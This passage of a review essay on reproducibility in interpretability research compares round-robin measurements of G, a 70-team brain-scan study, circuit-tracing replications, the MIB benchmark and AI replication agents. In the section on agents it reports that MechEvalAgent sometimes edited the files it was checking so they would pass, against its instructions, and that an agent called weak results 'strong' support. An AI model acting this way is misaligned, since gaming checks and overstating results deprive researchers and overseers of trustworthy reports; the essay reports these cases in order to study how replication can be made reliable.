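| BIPM, 2014 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 |
| University of California, Irvine, 2014 | 6.67435 | 0.00013 |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology, 2018 | 6.674484 | 0.000077 |

The last value differs from BIPM's 2014 value by about six combined standard uncertainties and from the same university's earlier value by about five.

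A simple test for the whole set is to divide each result's distance from the average by its uncertainty, square these numbers and add them up. If the uncertainties are right, the total Q should be about N − 1 for N results. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, a preprint by a single author, gets 195.7 for the 16 measurements, after allowing for the reported correlations between them. The expected total was about 15. The *Birge ratio*,

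R = √(Q/(N − 1)),

is therefore about 3.6, so the stated uncertainties are too small by roughly that factor overall. CODATA multiplies them all by 3.9, which is enough to bring every result within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value.

This gives the recommended value a more realistic uncertainty but leaves the errors undiscovered. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (2019) uses the term "dark uncertainty" for the extra spread that no laboratory's uncertainty budget explains. The type of experiment doesn't explain it either. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2025) report in *Activities of Working Group 13* that they cannot identify any systematic error associated with a particular method.

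These are some of the most careful experiments in physics, and several took years. If their uncertainty budgets omitted effects a few times larger than the stated uncertainty, a first budget for a circuit will probably omit some too. Comparing 16 experiments revealed the problem, which no single experiment could have done.

### Repeating one experiment with a hidden number

BIPM's two values for G were much higher than those of other groups, even though they looked especially well supported. BIPM used a *torsion balance*, in which four outer cylinders attract four smaller ones on a disk hanging from a thin metal strip. In one mode, the researchers measured how far the strip twisted. In the other, they applied a voltage to hold the disk still and calculated the force from the voltage. *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, a conference abstract, reports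 that the two modes agreed in 2001 and that a second version of the balance later gave a result that agreed with the first.

In 2016 BIPM sent the balance to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger and colleagues spent about ten years repeating the experiment. According to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*, they replaced the disk with one whose top and bottom were perfectly parallel, rewrote the control software and added a set of sapphire masses to the copper ones.

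Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French one, so a colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses. NIST reports that Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope containing the number in 2022, but stopped when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference on 11 July 2024.

The result, published in April 2026, was 6.67387, which NIST describes as 0.0235% below BIPM's. NIST's online record of the paper (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026, *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*) instead gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020. Either figure differs from BIPM's 2014 value by at least six times the combined standard uncertainty. CODATA's recommended value, 6.67430, lies between the NIST and BIPM values.

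So the agreement among BIPM's own results, across two modes and two versions of the apparatus, was weaker evidence than it seemed. The researchers had also worked towards that agreement. Parks, Speake and Davis, describing the second version, call obtaining agreement among its methods a "considerable challenge". Looking for the cause of a disagreement is good practice and often uncovers real errors. But people tend to stop looking once the numbers match, and any errors that cancel each other out will then remain.

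The disagreement does not show which institute is wrong. The Debrief quotes Schlamminger as saying that this was the first time anyone had repeated a measurement of G, and that the gap gives some idea of how reproducible such experiments are. This seems right, though one repetition allows only a rough estimate.

NIST's own results may also be less consistent than they look. NIST describes the results for copper and sapphire as virtually identical. Kumar lists the paper's four values, one for each material in each mode, and they differ by about 2.9 times as much as expected from their stated uncertainties and correlations. With the voltage on, sapphire gave 6.672637 and copper gave 6.673642, a difference more than half as large as the gap between NIST and BIPM.

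Using two materials may help explain the problem. The gravitational torque on the balance was less than half as large with sapphire as with copper, but the difference between the two modes was about 1.9 piconewton metres for both materials. A calibration error of a fixed percentage would have produced a smaller difference with sapphire. Kumar therefore suspects a constant unwanted torque, and proposes varying the distance between the masses to test this. The analysis uses only four points and treats their uncertainties as independent, so its conclusion is tentative.

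### How laboratories can agree and still be wrong

Seven of the 16 measurements of G, by the count in *Bayesian analysis of systematic errors* (2022), used the *time-of-swing* method. The experimenter times how quickly a hanging object twists back and forth with large masses in different positions, and calculates G from the change in frequency. The simplest calculation assumes that the fibre is equally stiff at both frequencies. In 1995 Kazuaki Kuroda pointed out that real fibres are slightly stiffer at higher frequencies, and that this makes the calculated G too large by a fraction of about

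1/(πQ),

where Q is now the fibre's quality factor, which is higher the more slowly the swinging dies away. With Q = 1,000, the error would be 0.03%, more than the gap between NIST and BIPM.

Several laboratories using similar fibres and the simple calculation would all have made this error in the same direction. Their results could have agreed very well, and adding laboratories with the same kind of fibre would not have helped. Experimenters have since learned to correct for the effect or use fibres with a much higher Q. Gundlach and Merkowitz (2000), in *Measurement of Newton's Constant Using a Torsion Balance with Angular Acceleration Feedback*, avoided it by putting the balance on a turntable that speeds up just enough to keep the fibre from twisting.

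In general, suppose each laboratory's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation σ_s and an independent part with standard deviation σ_i. The average of n laboratories then has a standard uncertainty of

√(σ_s² + σ_i²/n).

The scatter among laboratories reflects only σ_i, the standard deviation of their independent errors, and not σ_s, the standard deviation of the error they share. If σ_i is 0.02 and σ_s is 0.08, the average from five laboratories would appear from the scatter to have an uncertainty of 0.009, but its actual uncertainty would be 0.08. It would still be 0.08 with 100 laboratories, because averaging doesn't reduce a shared error.

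Interpretability groups could easily be in this position, because many use the same open-source libraries. In the invented example, suppose that the organisers and Groups A to D all used a library with a bug that raises faithfulness by 0.22, and that Group E wrote its own code. Group E's 0.62 would then be the only correct result, but none of the scores in the table would change.

Agreement is therefore more convincing when the laboratories have little in common. CODATA records correlations between results that share an apparatus, a laboratory or a calibration history. When Kumar tested whether NIST's value was consistent with the earlier ones, he left out BIPM's 2014 result because NIST had used the same balance. The organisers of an interpretability comparison could ask each group to declare its code, its source of altered sentences and any dictionary it downloaded, so that agreement among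 four groups using the same library would count for much less than agreement among four independent groups.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

When groups analyse exact copies of a network, any disagreement must come from their analyses, so the closest precedent is a study in which many teams analyse the same dataset.

Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in 2020. They gave 70 teams the same functional MRI scans of 108 people. The scans tracked blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, while people decided whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each team had to say whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses. One was that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, decreases as the possible loss gets larger. The teams chose their own methods, and no two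 used the same sequence of steps.

| Hypotheses | Teams that reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| One, on losses and the prefrontal cortex | 59 of 70 (84%) |
| Five others | Between 15 and 26 of 70 (21% to 37%) |
| Three on the amygdala | 4 of 70 (6%) each |

On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, where the maximum possible is 50%. For the five hypotheses in the middle row, two teams chosen at random would disagree 34% to 47% of the time, where the maximum is about 50%.

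The study of 15,840 analyses of IOI included many combinations that few researchers would have chosen. This is less of a concern for the brain study, because working researchers chose every analysis and knew that their work would be compared with that of others. In betting markets run alongside the study, researchers expected many more significant effects than the teams reported, even when they had analysed the data themselves.

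The teams agreed more before the last steps of the analysis. Each had produced a whole-brain map of the strength of the evidence at each point, and many of these maps were quite similar even when the teams gave opposite answers. To turn its map into a yes or no answer, a team had to set a threshold and decide where the region began and ended. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps statistically, they found significant effects for several hypotheses that most teams had rejected.

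This suggests asking interpretability groups to report the measured effect of every head, as well as the list of heads in a circuit. Two groups might measure nearly the same effect for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and still publish different circuits because one used a stricter cutoff. With all 144 effects, an organiser could tell this harmless disagreement from a serious one. Reporting them would not reconcile the IOI results that differed because of the choice of score or the way of disabling connections, since those choices change the effects themselves.

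All 70 teams also analysed scans of the same 108 people. If these people happened to respond unusually to losses, every team's results would have been affected. The agreement of 59 teams therefore shows that the effect appears under different analyses, but new scans are needed to find out whether it would appear in other people. Similarly, groups that all study one copy of GPT-2 small could establish how that copy solves the IOI task, but a model trained in the same way from another random seed might solve it differently.

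## Comparisons between interpretability groups so far

Interpretability researchers do not seem to have run anything like the 70-team brain-scan study, but they have compared results in less formal ways. A full round robin has six elements: the same item, a common protocol, independent work, stated uncertainty, an assigned value where one exists, and publication of all results. Each interpretability comparison so far has had only some of these.

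### A dispute over networks that combine permutations

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. If A moves the card in place 1 to place 2, and B moves the card in place 2 to place 5, then A followed by B moves the card in place 1 to place 5. Mathematicians call these 120 permutations, together with the rule for combining them, the group S₅. Several teams have trained small networks to combine two permutations. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, a network is trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and must predict the combinations for the other 8,640. The task suits interpretability research because its mathematics is completely known.

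Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such a network multiplies matrices. Representation theory assigns each permutation a a matrix ρ(a), in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out.

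Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this training setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts permutations into a few sets, called *cosets*, and treats all the members of a set alike. For example, one neuron might help to check whether A followed by B moves the card in place 1 to place 5. Suppose it assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. It takes the value of the place from which B fills place 5 and subtracts the value of the place to which A moves the card from place 1. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, and the combined permutation does move the card from place 1 to place 5. If B instead fills place 5 from place 4, the result is −2 − 2 = −4, and the card ends up elsewhere. The network turns negative results into zero, so it needs extra neurons to tell these cases apart.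 Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of starting place and final place, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence that the network multiplies matrices. According to Stander and colleagues, two of these fit an explanation based on cosets equally well. These were the correlation between the network's scores and the formula, and the loss of accuracy when the relevant parts were removed. Stander and colleagues could not find the other two, stored matrices and a step that multiplies them, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is just +1 or −1. They also replaced the rule that turns negative results into zero with one that removes the minus sign. The network's error fell further, as one would expect if all that matters is whether the result is zero.

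The two accounts were partly compatible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on S₅ and found both patterns in every one. They proved that a neuron's weights can show both patterns only if the weights come from a more specific structure, a set of vectors that the matrices only reorder. The simplest such set for S₅ consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which change places as the five cards do. Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that each neuron uses a particular type of matrix, and Stander and colleagues were right about the cosets. Neither team had worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

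Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far it scores the right answer above the others and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. Checking every pair of inputs gives the exact accuracy but took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the program based on shuffled vectors. That program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and nothing useful for about half. A program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for all 100.

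Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the 0% is weak evidence against the coset explanation, because they had to decide how to turn another team's informal explanation into a program. A guarantee close to 100% is much stronger evidence for an explanation. The method also makes failures visible, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

Wu and colleagues also found a problem with the earlier experiments by Stander and colleagues. Stander and colleagues had reversed the sign of one of a neuron's two inputs, which reduced accuracy to 0%, and then of both, which left accuracy at 100%, as the coset explanation predicts. But when Wu and colleagues tried the same interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit, the results went in the same direction, so the original results are only weak evidence for that explanation.

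Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for auditing standards, and write that the two explanations could not be compared because their methods differed. This seems too pessimistic, since the training setup was the same and Wu and colleagues could check for both patterns in the same networks. The earlier teams had described different properties of the same kind of weights, and each treated the property it described as the algorithm.

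As a comparison between laboratories, the dispute had a good test item but very little organisation. Each team trained its own networks, like laboratories that mix their own samples from a shared recipe. Each later team knew the earlier results before starting. The reconciliation came twenty months after the original explanation, and only because a third team took an interest. The two earlier teams might have noticed much sooner that they agreed about the neurons if someone had asked them both to report the same measurements on every neuron of one network.

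### Circuit tracing in five organisations

In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how a model arrives at its next token for one particular text. Making one takes several steps:

1. Train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, using only a few active features at a time. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks.
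2. Run the text through the model with these features standing in for the neurons.
3. Draw each active feature as a node, and connect the nodes with lines that give the size of each feature's effect on later features and on the output. Add *error nodes* for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
4. Remove the nodes and lines that hardly matter.
5. Suppress or strengthen some of the remaining features in the model itself, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

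In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published a joint account of their work with attribution graphs. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new implementations reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". Its attribution graph has features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". Other paths go from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

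*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes interventions on a similar sentence. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing those for Texas made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento". These changes are specific and rather surprising, so they are good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but they do not establish how much it relies on the shortcut.

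None of these replications used Claude 3.5 Haiku, because outside groups do not have its weights. They used small models that anyone can download, such as Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2 small. The method transferred successfully to these models, which gives some reason to trust Anthropic's results. But a correct graph for Gemma would not reveal a mistake specific to Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues note that the behaviours found in small models are often less exciting than those reported for Haiku, so the most striking claims have had the least outside checking.

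The organisations were not trying to work independently. Anthropic released its tools and, according to Lin, spent a lot of time helping the others implement the method properly. Four teams divided the work of developing and testing eleven types of transcoder to avoid duplication. This is a sensible way to make progress quickly, but duplication is the purpose of a round robin. A laboratory that corrects its procedure until the inventor approves also no longer provides an independent check on the inventor.

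### Two accounts of "greater than"

The closest thing to a direct comparison between groups concerns GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model usually predicts a number above 11. Michael Hanna and two colleagues explained this in 2023 by examining individual neurons. Whatever the starting year, the neurons they singled out tended to suppress years before it and promote years after it.

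Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisits the same model and task with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. The researchers found features that clearly contribute to the right answer, but few of them behave like Hanna's neurons. One of the most influential promotes large numbers, especially above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it can promote 62 after a war that began in 1790. Another contributes only if the starting year is between 6 and 14, and promotes numbers from about 10 to 30. Other features respond to odd starting years by promoting even numbers, which does not help with the task.

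One account has neurons that each make a comparison, while the other has many partial rules that together give the right answer. At least two differences in method might explain this. Hanna's team selected neurons by their effect over many starting years, whereas Goodfire selected features from a single sentence, the one about 1711, and used about 100 other starting years only to interpret them. Selecting from one sentence could easily favour features that are active near 11. The two teams also examined different components, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the features are narrow because transcoders are trained to use few features at a time.

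Changing one choice at a time would help to separate these explanations. If Goodfire selected its features over all starting years and the narrow ones disappeared from the top of the list, the choice of sentence would be the cause. If they remained, the transcoder would be the more likely cause. Hanna, who discovered the older mechanism, also co-wrote the joint account of how the new one differs. This makes misunderstandings less likely, but it is another way in which the work is not independent.

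### Helix or lookup table

A similar disagreement has come up over addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence in 2025 that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. For the last digit, this could work by spacing the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, 36° apart. In 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216° and 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The digit at 180° is 5, which is the last digit of the answer, 95.

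Attribution graphs for addition show features that work like entries in a lookup table, and they contain no helix. One such feature is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders may "shatter" geometric structures like the helix, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. A graph also covers only one sum, so a rule that holds for all sums would be hard to see in it.

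If they are right, the model may have a helix that the transcoder splits into separate features, in which case the instrument causes the disagreement. But the helix was found in open models such as GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, while Anthropic's best-known lookup features were found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and different models may also add differently. To find out, both groups would have to study the same open model.

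### Ranking methods on a common benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, is much more like an organised comparison. It fixes the models, the questions and the altered version of each question that supplies replacement activations. Fixing the altered questions matters because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, they largely define the task. For instance, replacing a name in an IOI sentence with a random one tests whether the model ranks the right name above a random name, rather than above the other name in the sentence.

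MIB also fixes the definition of faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component disabled, meaning set to its value from the altered question. The margin m is the model's score for the right answer to the original question minus its score for the right answer to the altered one. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" for the original question and "John" for the altered one. If m(N) = 4 and m(∅) = −4, a circuit with m(C) = 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

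A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, so nobody can gain by choosing a convenient cutoff. If C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the benchmark's two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how closely the method's circuits match the whole model, including components that work against the right answer, and 0 is best. A method that leaves out the harmful components might reach f = 2 at every circuit size, which would give it a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1. A method whose circuits always matched the model would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. In practice, the organisers estimate both metrics from a limited number of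 circuit sizes.

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a public competition in 2025. Arad and colleagues, who organised it, received ten methods from four teams. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits:

- Philipp Mondorf's team combined the scores from several existing methods.
- Yaniv Nikankin's team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of questions to another.
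- Nicolò Brunello's team scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections.

The best method depended on the metric. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one of Mondorf's combinations had the highest CPR, 2.43, compared with 1.89 for Nikankin's method. Nikankin's method did slightly better on CMD, scoring 0.02 against 0.03 (lower is better). Arad and colleagues found a similar split elsewhere and concluded there was no clear winner.

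The figures for Mondorf's combination also show how different the two metrics are. A CPR of 2.43 means that faithfulness averaged 2.43, so its average distance from 1 was at least 1.43. The CMD of 0.03 must therefore belong to a different set of circuits from the same method. Anyone who asks for this method's "IOI circuit" has to specify which metric the circuit should do well on.

The fourth team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered two methods for finding where a model stores a variable, such as the country of a city. These methods transform the activations so that a few directions carry the variable. The organisers then replace the values along those directions with values from another question and check whether the answer changes as expected. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate for countries was 58% with the best existing method and 70% with both new ones. Arad and colleagues warn that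 flexible transformations may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. A high benchmark score could therefore partly reflect the method rather than the model, as a probe's accuracy did on the BERT with random weights.

### What a leaderboard leaves out

Arad and colleagues kept one set of test questions private. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that do not occur in the public questions. Participants uploaded their circuits and the organisers calculated the scores, so teams could not tune their methods to the final test. Almost no other evaluation in the field is this strict.

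The results are still incomplete. The published tables cover five of the submitted circuit methods on 11 combinations of task and model, but only 21 of the 55 cells have a score. At most three combinations have scores from all three circuit teams. Arad and colleagues mention limited memory and computing power as possible reasons for the gaps. The organisers of a proficiency test would still worry about the gaps, because teams may be more likely to finish the cases that suit their methods. The tables also give no uncertainties, even though one private test set has only 50 questions, so readers can't tell whether a CMD of 0.02 is reliably better than 0.03.

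Even a complete table would not provide the between-laboratory variance, s_L², because each submitted method came from only one team. A better score could be due to the method or to the team's skill in tuning it. The organisers also calculated every score with the same code, which makes the ranking fair but could hide a bug. In a comparison closer to ISO 5725, five teams would implement the same published method from its description alone, apply it to GPT-2 small, and compute its CMD with their own code.

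The teams were also not fully separate. Eight people worked on both Mondorf's and Hirlimann's entries. Two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, co-wrote Nikankin's entry. There is no sign that they misused the private questions, and pilot institutes often take part in the comparisons they run. Two of the three circuit teams also started from versions of attribution patching, so an error in that method could have affected both.

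### Replication by AI agents

The main obstacle to a round robin is that few researchers want to spend weeks repeating someone else's work. AI agents could do it with less human effort. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce its results, and fills in a checklist. Humans spent an average of 2.2 hours on the same checklist, while the agent usually took less than an hour.

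Bai and colleagues checked 30 projects for reproducibility and coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the conclusions. AI agents produced 20 of the projects, ten by repeating known results and ten by exploring open questions, and humans wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

Some of the failures were serious. In one attempt to repeat the IOI work, an AI agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another project reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72 because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for two of its published experiments.

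The 90% does not mean that nine in ten interpretability findings are false. Missing software packages and needlessly repeated code also count as failures. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project, and a check counted as passed only if it passed every time. If each run has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound project on a check, and the runs are independent, the project has about a 27% chance of failing that check. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so the overall rate is weak evidence about human researchers.

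Human experts reviewed the same projects and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. If all 51 are real and the two searches were independent, we can estimate the total the way ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches: 87 × 118/67, or about 153, which would leave about 15 problems that nobody found. If humans and the agent tend to overlook the same things, the total would be higher. Only one expert checked each project, and the experts had co-written the paper, so even the agreement rate of over 80% is provisional.

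*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems only the main claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code. The systems had to design and run their own experiments. This is closer to an independent replication than rerunning the original code is, because a bug in that code cannot carry over.

Three human experts and two language models then graded the work of three systems. Mechanist, which the researchers had built for this purpose, came first. The human experts gave it 83% to 92% for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 percentage points more than Claude Code. Mechanist scored only 67% on papers about safety.

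These percentages measure the quality of the replications. They do not show how many of the 16 claims held up, and that missing figure matters more for a round robin. A system that contradicted the original paper could still get a good grade if it explained the difference plausibly. It would also help to know whether the underlying language model's training data covered the papers. An agent that remembers the published answer may look for it, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this kind of memory caused the IOI failure.

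### Are ten agents ten laboratories?

If ten agents based on the same language model all replicated a claim, their results would be partly independent. Each agent writes its own code, so a typing error by one is unlikely to recur in the others. But the agents were trained on the same texts and probably favour the same software libraries, the same way of disabling attention heads and the same standards of evidence.

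If the underlying model never detects a certain kind of flaw in an argument, all ten agents will miss it. Averaging over more agents cannot reduce this shared error, σ_s.

In the Mechanist experiments, Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and one of the two automated judges was Claude Opus 5, a model from the same family. The other judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also ranked Mechanist first, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one company's models. But human experts saw larger differences between the systems than the automated judges did. Wang and colleagues suggest that humans are more sensitive to subtle errors in method. If so, the automated judges share a weakness even though different companies made them.

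Agents based on one model should therefore count as one laboratory that has repeated its work, unless someone shows otherwise. One could test this by planting errors in a set of projects and recording which agents miss which errors. If agents from two companies rarely missed the same ones, they could reasonably count as two laboratories. The organisers would also have to keep the agents from altering the projects. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, although its instructions forbade this.

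### Government tests and closed models

Government institutes have organised something closer to a round robin, but it tested the behaviour of AI systems rather than their internal workings. Several countries with AI safety or security institutes formed an international network in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, answering from a given text without inventing facts, and abilities in several languages. They partly wanted to learn how details such as prompt wording and model settings affect the results. Later exercises covered safety in more languages and the testing of AI agents.

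In these exercises, separate institutes test the same item using a partly shared protocol, but they have not compared attribution graphs, circuits or feature dictionaries. A participating institute could report how well its test results agree with those of its partners, but it would have no such evidence for a claim about what happens inside the model.

Behavioural tests are easier to share because they only require sending questions to a model and reading its answers, which several institutes can do with a closed model. Patching and attribution graphs require access to the model's activations, and usually to its weights. The companies with the most capable closed models do not give outside groups this access, so a round robin on such a model would need the company's help.

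The company could offer to run other groups' code on its own computers. MIB already works a little like this, since participants send their circuits to the organisers for scoring. But the company would host the test, own the test item and often have made the claim being tested. Outside groups would have to trust it to run their code unaltered and to return unwelcome results. They could check part of this by having the company also run the code on an open model, then comparing the output with that of their own run.

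### The cases against the elements of a round robin

The table leaves out the government exercises because they did not test interpretability. "Partly" under independent work means the groups shared tools, people or an underlying language model.

| Case | Same item | Common protocol | Independent work | Stated uncertainty | Assigned value | All results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on permutations | Same recipe, but separately trained networks | For training, not for analysis | Separate teams, but later ones knew the earlier results | Only the accuracy guarantees of Wu and colleagues | None for the mechanism | Three papers, with no register of other attempts |
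| Circuit tracing | GPT-2 small for "greater than"; otherwise mostly different models | Shared method, with different choices | Partly | No | None, only earlier accounts to compare with | Selected examples |
| MIB and the 2025 competition | Yes | Yes for scoring; teams chose their own methods | Partly | No | Only for one built network, on which no submitted method has a score | Best methods only, with 34 of 55 cells empty |
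| MechEvalAgent | Yes, 30 projects | Yes, a checklist | Partly | Agreement rates, but no uncertainty for each finding | None; one human expert per project | Totals and examples |
| Mechanist | Yes, 16 claims | Yes for grading; systems designed their own experiments | Partly | For the grades, not for the claims | The published claim, which may be wrong | Average grades, but not how many claims held up |

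## Blind analysis of models

The later teams in the dispute over permutation networks knew what the earlier ones had found, and an AI agent repeating the IOI work may have remembered the published answer. Such knowledge can influence a result even when everyone is honest. *Blind analysis* guards against this by hiding the answer, or information that would reveal it, until the method and result are final. People use the word "blind" for several different practices:

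- hiding the result behind a secret offset
- hiding which sample is which
- planting a false signal without telling the analysts
- fixing the analysis in advance, or *preregistration*, which strictly speaking hides nothing

### How expectations affect a result

Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed well with one another but were about 17 km/s too low. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman (2005) quote an older explanation that an experimenter keeps looking for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops.

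They looked for the same pattern in 83 later measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. If the stated uncertainties were right, Q, the sum of squared distances, should have been about 83. It was 131 when they calculated the distances from the average published before each experiment, and 250 when they calculated them from the values accepted in 2004. The results were therefore closer to the averages already published than to the best later values. This doesn't prove bias, because experiments that shared a flawed technique would also have agreed with their predecessors.

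Small choices can add up too. Suppose a physicist has 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules that should each keep 90% of them. About 872 should remain, give or take 30 by chance. If the physicist adjusts each rule while watching the count, and each ends up keeping 1% more events than it should, about 963 will remain, an excess of three standard deviations even if there is no new particle. An interpretability researcher who watches the faithfulness while choosing a score, a cutoff and a way of disabling heads runs much the same risk.

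### A secret offset

KTeV, an experiment on the decay of particles called kaons, measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter. Its software displayed only a disguised result:

displayed value = s × true value + C

The computer set s to 1 or −1, generated the random number C, and hid both. In units of 10⁻⁴, C was typically about 60, while the physicists aimed for a precision of 1 or 2. With a true value of 20, s = −1 and C = −37, they would see −57. A correction that raised the true value to 22 would change the display to −59, so they couldn't tell whether they were moving towards the result they expected. They had to reveal s early to evaluate some systematic errors, but they removed C only a week before announcing the result.

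Klein and Roodman add a refinement that would suit a comparison between groups. Each group first disguises its results with its own secret numbers. When both have finished, they switch to a common pair of secret numbers and compare their disguised results, so they can look for mistakes before anyone knows the answer.

A secret offset prevents people from working towards a particular number, as it did in NIST's measurement of G, but it doesn't correct a faulty instrument or method. A program could disguise a neural network's faithfulness score in the same way. However, the offset C cancels when a researcher compares two versions of a circuit, so s would have to stay secret as well. The researcher also has the model and could calculate the real score in minutes. Offsets also can't disguise results that aren't numbers, such as a list of attention heads. Offsets would be most useful when several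 groups measure the faithfulness of a fixed circuit whose published score they all know.

### Hiding which sample is which

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to add, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and the horse failed. He had been responding to cues that the people around him gave unknowingly. Drug trials take the same precaution when neither patients nor doctors are told who is receiving the drug.

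Klein and Roodman warn that the methods they review for particle physics do not work if a person inspects each event and decides what it is. Labelling the items in a feature dictionary requires this kind of judgement, so hiding each item's origin would suit it better. An organiser could mix items from a trained model with items from a randomised copy, the control that *The Dead Salmons* recommends, and ask people to label them without knowing which are which. This would make people less likely to find meaning just because they expect it. It would not determine whether a neuron's label should be "doctor" or "male", because both labels fit the same texts.

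### Planting a signal

The physicists who tested Joseph Weber's claims with electrical pulses knew when they were sending them. The later gravitational-wave collaborations, LIGO and Virgo, went further and tested their own members with *blind injections*. The best-known exercise went like this:

1. The members agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add false signals to the data, or add none.
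2. On 16 September 2010 these colleagues moved the detectors' mirrors very slightly, as a wave from two collapsed stars spiralling together would.
3. Automatic searches noticed the signal within minutes, and the collaborations alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at its apparent source.
4. Analysts estimated how often noise alone would produce such a strong coincidence. They shifted one detector's recording in time relative to another's, so that no real wave could line up, and counted the coincidences that remained. The answer was less than once in 7,000 years.
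5. The members spent months checking the evidence and prepared a paper announcing a detection.
6. In March 2011 they opened "the envelope" at a meeting in California and learned that the signal was false.

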